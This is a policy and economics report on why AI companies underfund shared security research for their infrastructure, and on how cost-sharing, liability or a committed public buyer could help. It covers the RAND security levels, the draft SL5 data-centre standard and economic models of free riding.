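# Paying for shared security research on AI infrastructure: why firms struggle to fund it together and what a committed public buyer can do

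## What AI companies share, and what securing it requires

AI infrastructure is the chips, data centres, networks and software on which companies train and run advanced AI models. A handful of firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, build the most capable models and compete hard for customers. Their infrastructure differs much less than their models do, because they buy or rent most of their equipment from a small group of suppliers and run much of the same software. A flaw in a widely used chip or program therefore exposes several rivals at once. Protecting it better also helps all of them, including those that contributed nothing to the work.

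The asset most worth protecting is the model weights, the trained numbers that hold a model's abilities. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it, which costs far more than running it. The US research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of 2023, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words or so. A thief can also use the model without the developer's limits and monitoring.

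RAND grades security measures by the attackers they can probably stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) is enough against amateurs, SL2 against most professional hackers looking for easy targets, and SL3 against criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. SL4 stops most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups. SL5 stops most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority, and in 2024 RAND judged SL5 not yet achievable. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) applied a similar five-level scheme to research know-how, some of which can leak in a brief conversation.

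### The layers of AI infrastructure

Accelerators are specialised chips that do the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five US firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google relies mostly on accelerators it designs itself, called TPUs, while the other four have acquired most of their capacity from Nvidia. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

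Some AI companies use several chip designs. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs (Anthropic, 2026). This makes it less dependent on one supplier, but it also means that a new protection in Nvidia's chips would cover only part of its computing. Companies that commission their own chips still rely on shared suppliers. The US chip company Broadcom co-designs Google's TPUs (ITPro, *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*) and developed OpenAI's first accelerator, Jalapeño, with OpenAI.

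Every server also carries firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine and controls its parts from beneath the operating system. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) count attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to AI data centres, because malicious code at this level runs with high privileges and survives reinstallation of the operating system. One target is the baseboard management controller, a small processor that lets administrators monitor, restart and update a server remotely. A company that rents its servers seldom writes any of this code. It comes with the hardware, so two rival labs that rent the same model of server may well run the same firmware.

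Interconnects are the high-speed links that let thousands of accelerators work as one machine. Nvidia's NVLink joins chips within a rack, and networks such as InfiniBand join the racks. During training, the chips constantly exchange intermediate results over these links, so an intruder who can read that traffic may not need to break into any chip. Here too, companies have few products to choose from, and those that use the same product share its weaknesses.

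Competing AI companies sometimes use data centres with the same owner. In May 2026 Anthropic took over the entire capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. SpaceX also owns xAI, a rival lab, which continues to run from a second site, Colossus 2, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Google has rented capacity from the same group, as the technology blogger Alderson noted in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (2026). A tenant can choose its own software and guard its own accounts, but the landlord owns the building, cabling and power supply.

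Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way trust problem when several tenants share the same machines. Users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights kept safe, and the operator wants protection from the code that tenants bring in. For example, an accelerator that fails to clear its memory after one customer's job may expose remnants of that customer's data to the next. Guo and Tomlinson also consider the global hardware supply chain concentrated and poorly secured, partly because the rush for AI equipment has shortened development cycles. A state that plants a backdoor in a server or network switch before delivery can reach whoever buys it.

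AI companies have more in common in their software than in any other layer. Developers at competing firms build models with PyTorch, an open-source library that is free to use and modify, and many schedule their computing jobs with Kubernetes or Slurm, which are also open source. In December 2022 attackers planted a malicious package called torchtriton among the components PyTorch depends on. The companies keep the layers above this private: weights, training data, in-house code and research methods.

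### Research and operations

Security operations are the daily running of a firm's defences. A typical example is the security operations centre, a team that watches one company's system logs for signs of intrusion. If Anthropic's team catches an intruder, Anthropic is safer, but OpenAI is about as exposed as before. The firm that pays gets nearly all of the benefit, and it must keep paying because the monitoring is continuous.

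Security research produces new protective methods, designs or evidence. One current problem is how to stop attackers who control the host, the ordinary computer that feeds work to an accelerator, from reading the weights in the accelerator's memory. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a protected area in the host's own processor. The standard, a draft from a task force that includes lab security staff, government specialists and data centre operators, calls for accelerators that can shut out the host by themselves. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, demonstrates one way to do this. Once a chip maker builds such a feature into a product, every customer gets it, including those who did not help pay for the years of work behind it.

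The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), published in January, is a call for information to support a joint research programme of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre. It lists eight areas with open problems that the programme may explore.

| Research area | What the work would provide |
|---|---|
| Commodity cross-domain solutions | Standard products that separate systems of different trust levels and control what passes between them, without slowing AI workloads |
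| Trusted computing foundations | Evidence, from start-up onwards, that hardware, firmware, software and weights are in their approved state (attestation) |
| Digital rights management for models | Controls that make weights harder to copy, and checks that a system runs exactly the approved weights |
| Verifiable confidential compute | Hardware that protects data while a chip is working on it, with fewer leaks through side channels such as timing or power use |
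| Advanced cryptography | Ways to compute while exposing less of the data and the model |
| Protective monitoring of interconnects | Detection of intruders who move between machines or carry data out over the high-speed links |
| Observability and telemetry | Records from the whole system that reveal anomalies and help investigators after an incident |
| Adversarial machine learning defence | Protection against attackers who learn about a model or its data from its answers |

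A lab can study the last of these on its own models. But attestation and confidential computing depend on features that only chip and firmware makers can add, and the UK government asked respondents to spell out such dependencies. Monitoring and telemetry involve both research, such as developing a better detector, and operations, such as staffing the desk that receives its alarms. None of the eight areas covers the building itself, where some of the longest delays occur.

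### Why some of the research takes years

The chip design cycle sets the pace for hardware. An AI chip typically takes more than 100 engineers three to four years to reach tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, according to Synopsys' *Creating an AI Accelerator Chip in 18 Months with Neuchips*. Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, was contrasting this with a customer that had needed only 18 months with about 30 engineers. Cycles have since shortened further, with OpenAI and Broadcom taking nine months from initial design to tape-out for Jalapeño, according to Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*.

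Tape-out is still some way from a working product, because the first version of a complex chip rarely goes into production, according to the industry analysts at SemiAnalysis. A redesign usually requires a new set of masks, the stencils that print the circuit, which costs tens of millions of dollars for an advanced chip and adds months to the schedule. Any security feature also has to be ready before the design is fixed. Thiergart and colleagues say such features take years to develop and warn customers to approach chip makers during the architecture phase, since they cannot influence the product plan afterwards. Faster chip cycles shorten the wait for the next generation if a feature misses one, but they do not shorten the research that has to come first.

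Buildings are harder to change than chips. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues want the rooms around sensitive systems to be enclosed by walls, floor and ceiling without gaps, and to have no windows unless safety codes require them. Shielding has to block radio emissions that could reveal to a listener outside what the computers are doing, and conditioned power lines have to prevent the same kind of leak through the electricity supply. Every duct and cable must pass through the enclosure without opening a hole in it. Builders can do all this during construction, but doing it later around a hall full of running accelerators would probably mean emptying the hall.

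These requirements are based on US government rules for rooms that hold classified material, and the task force thinks SL5 may need an updated version with additions for AI data centres. Someone has to work out those additions for halls that use hundreds of megawatts before an architect can include them in a design. Guo and Tomlinson found no established standards specifically for the security of AI data centres as of July 2026, even for the computing equipment inside.

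Formal proof is slow for other reasons. Engineers write an exact mathematical statement of what a chip or program must do and must never do, then prove that the design satisfies it for every possible input. Ordinary testing covers only the inputs someone tried. RAND includes formal verification of key hardware components in its benchmark for SL5. Automation can speed up the proving, but people still have to decide what belongs in the statement, and a late design change can invalidate the proof. A chip with proven logic may still leak secrets through its power consumption if the statement doesn't cover it.

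### The economic terms

Suppose a team works out how an accelerator can shut out a compromised host, tests the method and publishes it. The published method is a public good, because anyone can use it without paying and without leaving less for others. A chip maker can still charge for chips that use the method, so the chips themselves are not pure public goods.

A lab is free riding if it lets its rivals fund the work and then adopts the method without paying. The part of the benefit of a firm's research that goes to others, such as this lab, is called a spillover.

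A breach can also harm people outside the firm, and this part of the harm is called an external cost. For example, thieves might steal a model's weights and use the model to break into hospital computers, harming the hospitals and their patients. When the firm sets its security budget, it will weigh the potential loss of its trade secrets and some of its reputation, but it has much less reason to count the hospitals' losses.

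Firms and governments can pay for this kind of research in several ways. Under cost sharing, several firms, or firms and a government, each pay part of the cost of a research programme. For example, three labs and a ministry might jointly fund a method of encrypting traffic between accelerators. Push funding pays for research while it is under way, whether or not it succeeds, as with a grant to a university group that studies how accelerators leak information through their power use. Pull funding pays only for a result, as with a prize for the first accelerator that withstands a fixed set of attacks.

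A committed public buyer is a government body bound in advance to buy a product that meets a stated specification. A defence ministry would be one if it signed a contract for 10,000 host-proof accelerators before any existed. Health funders have used a similar arrangement, the advance market commitment, for vaccines.

In its January 2026 call for information, the UK government asked who the likely customers for better security would be and how much investment the threats justified. It did not promise to buy anything, and it stated that the call was neither a procurement nor a funding competition. A chip designer who read the call learned which problems the government considered important, but not whether anyone would buy the solution. The remaining questions are who pays for research that every company would use, and whether a promised public purchase changes the answer.

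## Why firms pay too little: the economics and the measurements

A company can make careful, well-informed decisions about security and still spend less than would be best for everyone, because others bear some of the costs of its security failures and because it can use shared research without helping to fund it. Economists have modeled both problems and measured similar effects in other industries, but they have hardly measured them for AI.

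### One company's security budget

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) worked out how much a firm should spend to protect a single set of information, such as a customer list or a strategic plan. Model weights would also qualify. The calculation starts with the potential loss, L, which is the money the firm would lose in a breach multiplied by the probability that someone attempts one. If the firm spends nothing extra on protection, an attempt succeeds with probability v, called the vulnerability, and the firm's expected loss is v times L.

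If the firm spends z on protection, the probability that an attempt succeeds falls from v to S(z, v), called the breach function. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers this probability by less than the dollar before it, and that no finite budget brings it to zero. Spending z reduces the expected loss by [v − S(z, v)] × L. The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar.

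A sensible budget is therefore always smaller than the expected loss. For two families of breach functions, Gordon and Loeb proved a much lower limit, 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. In the first family, S = v/(αz + 1)^β, α and β describe how effective the spending is, and the limit falls to 25% when β = 1. In the second, S = v^(αz + 1), very exposed information is so expensive to protect that the firm may do best to spend nothing on protecting it. Gordon and Loeb's example is a company trying to sell a business unit. So many people may know about the sale that watching them all would cost more than it saved.

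The 37% limit holds only for certain shapes of the breach function, and it assumes that the firm can buy protection in small amounts. A single measure that cost $45 million and eliminated an expected loss of $50 million would be worth buying, even at 90% of the loss. Later theorists relaxed one of the model's conditions and obtained optimal budgets of up to 100% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb also excluded national assets and catastrophic losses, because they assume a firm that cares only about average outcomes, and few people would treat a small chance of ruin that way. A hostile state's theft of a leading AI model could well be such a loss. For AI companies, the Gordon-Loeb model is more useful for comparing what a firm would choose to spend with what society would choose than for setting a budget.

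In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, extended the model to compare the best security budget for the firm with the best one for society. They added the external cost of a breach to the firm's own loss and asked what budget would minimise the total. They showed that the best budget for society is larger than the firm's by at most 37% of the expected external loss.

Suppose an AI company is certain to face an attack, which succeeds with probability 0.5/(0.1z + 1) if the company spends z million dollars on protection. A successful attack costs the company $100 million and outsiders $300 million. If the company counts only its own losses, the next dollar it spends reduces its expected loss by 5/(0.1z + 1)² dollars. This reduction equals one dollar when 0.1z + 1 is the square root of 5, so the company stops spending at about $12.4 million. If it also counted outsiders' losses,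 the reduction would be 20/(0.1z + 1)² dollars, and the company would spend about $34.7 million.

| $ million | Spending | Chance of a breach | Company's expected loss | Outsiders' expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spending | 0 | 50% | 50.0 | 150.0 | 200.0 |
| Best for the company | 12.4 | 22.4% | 22.4 | 67.1 | 101.8 |
| Best for society | 34.7 | 11.2% | 11.2 | 33.5 | 79.4 |

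The company would have to spend another $22.4 million to go from the budget that is best for itself to the one that is best for society, and its own expected loss would fall by only $11.2 million. Outsiders would gain $33.5 million. They could cover the company's shortfall and still benefit overall, but they are scattered, and most of them don't know in advance that they are at risk.

Research makes the gap wider because an unfinished research project usually protects nobody. A company that tends to do too little in everyday operations may therefore do no research at all. Suppose the spending in this example has no effect until someone has completed a project to develop the protective method. With the method available, the company's best budget reduces its total cost from $50 million to $34.7 million, so it will pay at most the $15.3 million difference for the project. Society gains $120.6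 million. A $60 million project is therefore clearly worth doing, but the company will spend nothing on it or on the protection that would have followed.

### Five companies and one research programme

Companies can try to solve this by sharing the cost. Imagine a three-year, $300 million programme to develop and test accelerators that can shut out a compromised host computer. Its total benefit would be $800 million, with $80 million going to each of five AI companies and $400 million to everyone else, including hospitals. The five companies would together receive $400 million in benefits, so they would gain as a group even if nobody else contributed.

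No company will pay for the programme alone, because it would spend $300 million to gain $80 million. Two or three companies splitting the cost would also lose money. If four companies pay $75 million each, each has a net gain of $5 million. This arrangement is stable, meaning that no company would benefit from changing only its own decision. If one of the four withdrew, the programme would fall short of $300 million and that company would lose its $5 million net gain. The fifth company receives the full $80 million without paying, so it has no reason to join.

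It would be fairer for all five companies to pay $60 million each and gain $20 million each. But that works only if each company believes the programme would stop if it left. If one left, the other four would still gain by raising their payments to $75 million each, so a company that expects them to do so will leave. To prevent this, the four would have to threaten to abandon a programme that still benefits them, and the fifth may not believe the threat.

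An outcome where nobody pays is also stable. If four companies contribute nothing, the fifth can't improve its position by contributing. All five would prefer a funded programme, but no single company can bring it about.

The outcome depends on what the companies expect of each other. Each would like to be the one that pays nothing, because it would then gain $80 million rather than $5 million. Suppose they have to decide at the same moment, without talking, and get their money back if fewer than four join. In one equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that no company wants to change alone, each company joins with a probability of one in four, and the programme goes ahead less than 2% of the time. Real companies can talk first, which should improve the odds considerably, but they would spend some of that time arguing about which of them pays nothing.

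Rivalry makes agreement even harder, because the company that doesn't pay has $75 million more than its competitors to spend on chips or staff. If this costs each of the four paying companies more than $5 million in lost business, they are better off without the programme.

But the problem disappears if one company benefits enough. If the programme were worth $350 million to the largest of the five, that company would fund all of it and the others would benefit without paying. Some technology companies are large enough to make this plausible for some projects. A chip maker might also fund the work and recover the cost by charging more for its chips, if customers will pay extra for the protection and competitors can't copy it quickly.

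Even if the five companies cooperated perfectly, they would not fund every programme worth funding. At a cost of $450 million, the programme would still be worth $350 million more to society than it costs, but the companies would lose $50 million as a group. Cost sharing can stop them from free riding on each other, but it gives them no reason to pay for the benefit to hospitals.

### Paying in stages

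Companies would probably pay for a three-year programme year by year. In the four-company arrangement, each member pays $25 million a year. A member gains $5 million if the programme is completed, but loses $25 million if it collapses after the first year and leaves nothing usable. If p is the probability of completion, joining is worthwhile only if 5p is greater than 25(1 − p), so p must be above 83%. A company that thinks its partners have a one-in-five chance of walking away should stay out, even though the finished programme would benefit all of them.

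Staged payments give the partners a reason to walk away. After the first year, the members can't recover the $100 million they have spent, so only the remaining $200 million matters to their decisions. Three members can now finish the programme for about $67 million each, which is less than the $80 million it is worth to each of them. The fourth can therefore leave, save $50 million and still expect to receive the results. But if two members leave for this reason, the other two would have to pay $100 million each, and the programme stops. An agreement among four companies that was stable at the start may therefore collapse after a year, even though each company still values the research as much as before.

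Admati and Perry (1991), in *Joint Projects without Commitment*, analysed a more general version of this problem. Partners take turns contributing to a project until it is complete, but they can't sign enforceable contracts or get their contributions back. Admati and Perry proved that the game has only one equilibrium path, on which the partners may fail to complete projects worth more than they cost. They then changed one rule, so that partners make pledges and pay only if and when the pledges cover the whole cost. The outcome of this version, which they call a subscription game, is efficient.

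The five companies could imitate the subscription game with a contract that takes effect only once members have pledged the full $300 million and then binds them for all three years. Members would no longer have to fear that their partners will leave, but the contract would not bring in the fifth company, because the pledges of the other four are enough.

Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews reached a more hopeful result in 2000 for projects without binding contracts. In their model, players can contribute any amount in any period and see the group's total so far. If the players are patient, have similar preferences and have enough time, they essentially complete the project in some equilibria. Small steps help because each one puts little money at risk, and because a player who stops contributing can expect the others to stop too. For a research programme, this suggests quarterly payments tied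 to visible progress instead of large annual ones. However, Marx and Matthews showed only that such cooperation is possible, and companies may not achieve it. Progress in security research is also harder to see than a running total of money, since a team may work for a year before anyone knows whether its design resists attack.

No contract can guarantee that the research succeeds. If four companies pay $75 million each, and each would gain $80 million from success, each must believe that success is at least 94% likely to justify paying. If all five pay, each share falls to $60 million and the threshold to 75%. For society, the threshold is 37.5%, because the $300 million programme would produce $800 million in benefits if it succeeded. A programme with a 50% chance of success would therefore be a good investment for society but a bad one for the companies, even if all five paid. Much of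 the research that AI infrastructure needs is probably like this, likely enough to succeed to justify the cost to society but not to the companies.

### Best shots and weakest links

In the five-company example, only the total amount of money matters. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that efforts can combine in other ways. Suppose five companies put 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 units of effort into a common defence. If only total effort counts, the group has 15 units of protection. Under the weakest-link rule, protection equals the smallest contribution, so the group has 1 unit. Under the best-shot rule, protection equals the largest contribution, so the group has 5 units and the other four contributions add nothing.

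All three rules apply somewhere in AI infrastructure. Looking for bugs in a shared library such as PyTorch depends mostly on total effort, since each extra hour of testing may find something new. Securing a network whose machines trust each other is closer to a weakest link, because an intruder needs only one unprotected machine to get in. Finding a method to protect weights from a compromised host is closer to a best shot, because once one team has a working design, a second team's inferior design is of little use.

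Hirshleifer showed that groups underprovide a public good less severely under the weakest-link rule and more severely under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, a company that cuts its effort immediately lowers its own protection, so it can't free-ride. Under the best-shot rule, a company that expects another to succeed has no reason to try. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions in experiments where participants contributed in sequence. The results strongly confirmed the theory for all three rules.

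The economist Hal Varian later applied the same three rules to the reliability of computer systems. He found that when reliability depends on total effort, the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free-ride. When it depends on the weakest link, the participant with the lowest ratio sets the level for the whole group. Adding participants therefore tends to make a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable. This suggests that an AI supply chain will be hard to secure if it has hundreds of small component makers, some of which have little to lose from a breach.

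The rule that applies to a security technology can change during its life. Finding a working design is mostly a best-shot problem. A few good teams are enough, although several independent attempts raise the chance that one succeeds, and a company such as Anthropic, which uses three families of chips, needs a version for each. Once the design exists, adoption is often a weakest-link problem. If several labs know the same valuable training method, for example, a spy can steal it from whichever lab has not installed the new protection. One payer willing to fund a serious attempt is enough for the research, but nearly every company then has to adopt the result, including those that would rather not bother. A government may therefore fund excellent research that goes unused.

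Firms do not always underinvest in security, however, because some protection only diverts the attacker to another firm. Farrow and Szanton (2016) included this diversion when they extended the Gordon-Loeb model in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*. In games where the attacker always chooses the least protected target, players can spend more than is best for the group, because each tries to stay slightly better protected than the weakest. AI labs with similar models may face the same incentive, since a state that wants a powerful model may not care whose it steals. But the argument applies to defences that one lab keeps for itself, because a published method that all the labs adopt leaves the attacker with no easier target among them.

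Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal studied a related problem, in which a company protects itself but remains exposed to its neighbours' carelessness. In their main example in *Interdependent Security* (2002), two airlines decide whether to screen checked baggage. Neither can inspect bags transferred from the other. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane, and a 10% chance of passing one to the other airline. These probabilities are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple. An explosion costs 1,000 and screening costs 185.

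If the other airline screens its bags, screening is worthwhile, because it costs 185 and removes an expected loss of 200. If the other airline doesn't, screening is worth only 180, less than it costs, because in one out of ten cases where it prevents an explosion from the airline's own bags, a transferred bag would have destroyed the plane anyway. So either both airlines screen or neither does, and both outcomes are stable. Each airline pays 185 when both screen, compared with an expected loss of 280 when neither does.

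A small subsidy, slightly more than 5, is enough to move both airlines from the bad outcome to the good one. It makes screening worthwhile for one airline even if the other does nothing, and the other then finds it worthwhile to screen without a subsidy. In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) gave general conditions under which a change by some participants leads the rest to change too, and they noted that their framework also covers some aspects of investment in research. In a best-shot problem, a small subsidy is not enough, because somebody has to pay for the whole attempt.

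Computer networks are worse than airlines in that a virus can spread from one machine to all the others, whereas a bomb can explode only once. With the same probabilities and losses, protecting a computer is worth 180 to its owner if it has one unprotected neighbour, about 77 if it has nine, and about 1 if it has 49. The benefit approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows, because the owner will almost certainly suffer the loss anyway. This reasoning applies to companies that share a data centre or a supplier's update system, but less well to two labs on separate networks, where a break-in at one does not by itself open a path to the other.

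Companies would have more reason to spend on security if they had to pay for the harm their carelessness causes. In the airline example, a company liable for damage to the other airline would be willing to spend up to 300 on screening. Kunreuther and Heal doubted that liability would work well in practice, because establishing the cause of a loss can be slow and expensive. Forensic experts needed many months to trace the bomb that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 to a particular bag. Tracing an attack on a hospital to a stolen AI model, and the theft to a flaw in a rented server, would probably be harder. Without reliable liability, companies do not bear most of the costs they impose on others.

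### What economists have measured

These models explain why firms would invest too little, but the size of the gap depends on numbers the models don't provide. The best evidence on research spillovers comes from studies of US firms in general. A competitor's research can help a company, which learns from it, or hurt the company by drawing away its customers, and these effects are hard to separate. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated them by measuring how close firms are in the technologies they work on and, separately, in the products they sell. The two measures can differ because companies may develop similar technology for different customers.

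Simply comparing firms can also mislead. If a scientific breakthrough leads a whole industry to do more research and earn more money, each firm will seem to have benefited from the others' work. Bloom and colleagues dealt with this by using changes in federal and state tax incentives, which lead some firms to do more research for reasons unrelated to any breakthrough. The economists could then see how other firms with similar technology fared. They found that the benefits of shared knowledge were much larger than the harm from lost customers, and that the total return to society was at least twice the return to the firm that did the research.

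Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the analysis with another 15 years of data, up to 2015. Spillovers were about as large as in the mid-1980s, but the ratio of social to private returns had risen to four, from about three. At a ratio of four, a firm keeps only a quarter of the benefit from each additional dollar it spends on research.

This does not mean that firms should do four times as much research, because the right increase depends on how quickly the returns fall as spending grows. In the earlier example of a single AI company, the total loss was four times the private loss, but the best budget for society was only 2.8 times the company's own.

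The studies also average over all kinds of corporate research, and firms may keep more or less of the benefit from security research than from other research. Customers pay for improvements they notice, but few can tell whether a chip's memory protection would stop a skilled attacker, so the firm would keep less of the benefit than usual. On the other hand, companies often keep their defensive methods secret, so rivals learn less from them than from a published patent. Bloom and colleagues found lower social returns for smaller firms, which tend to work in technical niches where fewer others can use the results. By the same reasoning, research on a widely used accelerator should have larger spillovers than research on one lab's private software.

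External costs are harder to measure, partly because indirect victims may not know what caused their losses. Matteo Crosignani, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva estimated these costs for NotPetya, malware that spread in June 2017 from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world and destroyed data on their computers. They compared customers of the companies it hit directly with similar firms whose suppliers had escaped. The customers' profits fell too, and the effect on them was about four times as large as the initial drop in profits at the companies hit directly. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered more.

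The example of the single AI company assumed that outsiders lose three times as much as the company. With the NotPetya ratio of four, the best budget for society rises from $34.7 million to $40 million, while the company would still choose $12.4 million. The comparison is loose, though, because NotPetya stopped deliveries and production, so its effects appeared in company accounts within months. A company whose AI model is stolen can keep using it. The harm comes later, if at all, from what the thief does with the copy, and the victims may have no business relationship with the company. A single attack is also weak evidence about the average one, especially when economists choose to study it because it was so destructive.

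*The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), a report by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, also warned that external costs may lead even rational private firms to invest too little in cybersecurity, and that breaches in critical infrastructure may be especially damaging to the wider economy. Farrow and Szanton used court cases to estimate roughly how large these external costs are and how much of them the legal system makes firms pay. Court records are one of the few sources on this, but they miss harms that nobody detected or that victims could not trace to a particular firm.

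There appear to be no comparable estimates for AI infrastructure. The cost of training a model is a poor guide to what a company loses when someone steals it, since the company still has the model and can keep selling access to it. The company's loss depends on how much business the thief takes away, and the loss to outsiders depends on how dangerous the model is and who ends up with it. Nobody has a good estimate of the breach function either. State attacks on AI labs are rare compared with ordinary cybercrime, and some may never become known, so there is no long record from which to estimate how much a given amount of spending reduces the risk.

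The benefits of a shared research programme are also unknown. To estimate them, economists would need to know how much each lab and chip maker spends on security research, as distinct from daily operations, and which results others later adopted. The $80 million and $400 million in the five-company example are invented, and a government that wanted to fund such research would have to estimate the real figures before deciding how much to offer.

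## AI data centres built to resist state attackers

According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, no existing facility can run the most advanced AI models at full use while defending them against a capable state that makes attacking them a priority. RAND calls the protection this would require Security Level 5 (SL5). Much of the research still needed to reach SL5 would help every AI company, but the companies have jointly funded very little of it.

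### What SL5 requires

In a draft dated March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues made the first attempt to turn SL5 into specific requirements. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public. This attacker can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation and use access that a state has built up over decades. The requirements are intended mainly for an AI lab whose models are close to doing all the research on the next models.

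The design centres on a network with no connection to the outside world. Small sections of this network, called weight enclaves, contain the model weights and the machines that need them, for example to train or run the model. Programmers must write and try out code elsewhere in the network, and it can enter an enclave only after it has been tested and cryptographically signed.

Each enclave also has a physical limit on how fast data can leave it. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while its answers are short, so a slow enough link lets the answers out but makes stealing the weights impractical. A link of one megabit per second can carry about 20,000 words every second, but a thief who took over the whole link would need 93 days to send out one terabyte. The limit holds even if the thief has defeated every other defence. But 20,000 words a second is enough for only about 400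 users at once if each receives 50 words a second. That might suit a lab's own researchers, but not a product with millions of customers. Thiergart and colleagues do not settle what the limit should be.

The draft standard also makes it difficult to train a model across several sites. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft does this with dedicated fibre-optic cables between data centres. Under the standard, each enclave must fit in one facility, and anything too large for the slow link has to travel between enclaves on encrypted disks or similar media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may rule out training across distant sites, and they ask for evidence on whether anyone can secure long-distance links well enough to relax the rule.

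The draft covers only requirements that take years to meet. The SL5 Task Force, which produced it, wants labs to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. Chips, shielded buildings and a vetted workforce take longer than six months, so a lab has to start on them before it knows whether it will need them, which makes the work hard to justify in a company budget.

### Three requirements and the research behind them

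An accelerator that blocks a compromised host from accessing its memory meets only part of the hardware requirement, because the host still controls which operations the accelerator runs. Suppose one approved operation copies data between areas of the accelerator's memory, and another returns results to the host. Each is harmless alone, but an attacker could use the first to copy weights into the results area and the second to collect them. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and write that current products have no mechanism to prevent it.

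Two defences seem promising. The accelerator's firmware could check that operations run only in an approved order, as in the Ascend-CC research design. Alternatively, engineers could merge many small operations into one larger program and verify that it leaks nothing. It is still unclear whether either method can handle everything a lab does with its weights, including training, fine-tuning and research into the model's inner workings.

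Firmware checks need the chip maker's cooperation and would reach all its customers. A lab can write and verify merged programs on its own, or perhaps with university specialists, but the results would fit particular chips and workloads, so rivals would gain less from them. A lab acting alone may therefore prefer merged programs even if firmware checks would be better for the industry.

Attacks on the physical chip are harder for outsiders to study because the designs are secret. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against attackers who measure its power use or electromagnetic emissions, but independent researchers can't easily check this. The chip makers would have to do the research themselves or give others access to their designs.

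A large unknown for buildings is how much shielding AI hardware needs. The draft standard calls for racks that weaken escaping signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. This figure comes from a US National Security Agency specification for shielded enclosures, and Thiergart and colleagues don't settle whether less shielding would be enough. They also haven't settled whether enclaves need their own racks, rooms or buildings, or how to keep shared power and cooling systems from becoming a path between secure areas.

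Answering these questions would require measuring what a hall full of working accelerators emits and how much an attacker could learn from it. Data centre companies have the halls, but much of the expertise is in government, and some of it is secret. IFP notes that the US government has held back some of its anti-tamper technology in the past. IFP proposes that the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy support small pilot centres that run models but do not train them, where companies and agencies could test security technologies together. A shielded building would protect only its occupants, but every company planning a secure data centre could use the measurements, including those that had waited for others to pay.

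SL5 also requires staff whom no foreign state has recruited or blackmailed. Under the draft standard, only people with the highest of five trust levels may enter secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Candidates would fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. For the most sensitive jobs, companies would also interview candidates and their references. But companies can use only sources legally open to them, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against the attackers they have in mind. They also don't know how to screen foreign citizens to the same standard, or how much staff monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in California and Illinois.

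Labs cannot easily rely on government clearances to vet staff. Thiergart (2025) argued in the conference talk *Security* that clearances take too long for the AI industry, and that the strict separation of information in secret government programmes would reduce labs' productivity too much. Researchers could study which checks catch disloyal employees, and all labs could use the results. But joint research funding cannot provide access to classified information or new legal powers. If labs turn out to need these, only a government can provide them.

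### How far behind the companies are

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how well AI companies protect their weights. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart gave a personal estimate that most leading labs were somewhere between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, and that the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4. If she was right, a typical lab could stop most ordinary hackers but could not count on stopping criminal syndicates or disloyal employees. Thiergart knows the labs' security staff through the Task Force, but she stressed that companies don't publish this information. Her estimate is also 18 months old, and labs have had good reasons to improve since then.

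The IAPS study draws on interviews with and input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich, who wrote it, conclude that new data centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. They consider improvements most urgent against attacks that are specific to AI hardware, need the skills of a state, or exploit weaknesses that several vendors share responsibility for. If the economic argument is right, these shared weaknesses will be the most neglected, because no vendor gets the full benefit of fixing a flaw that spans several products.

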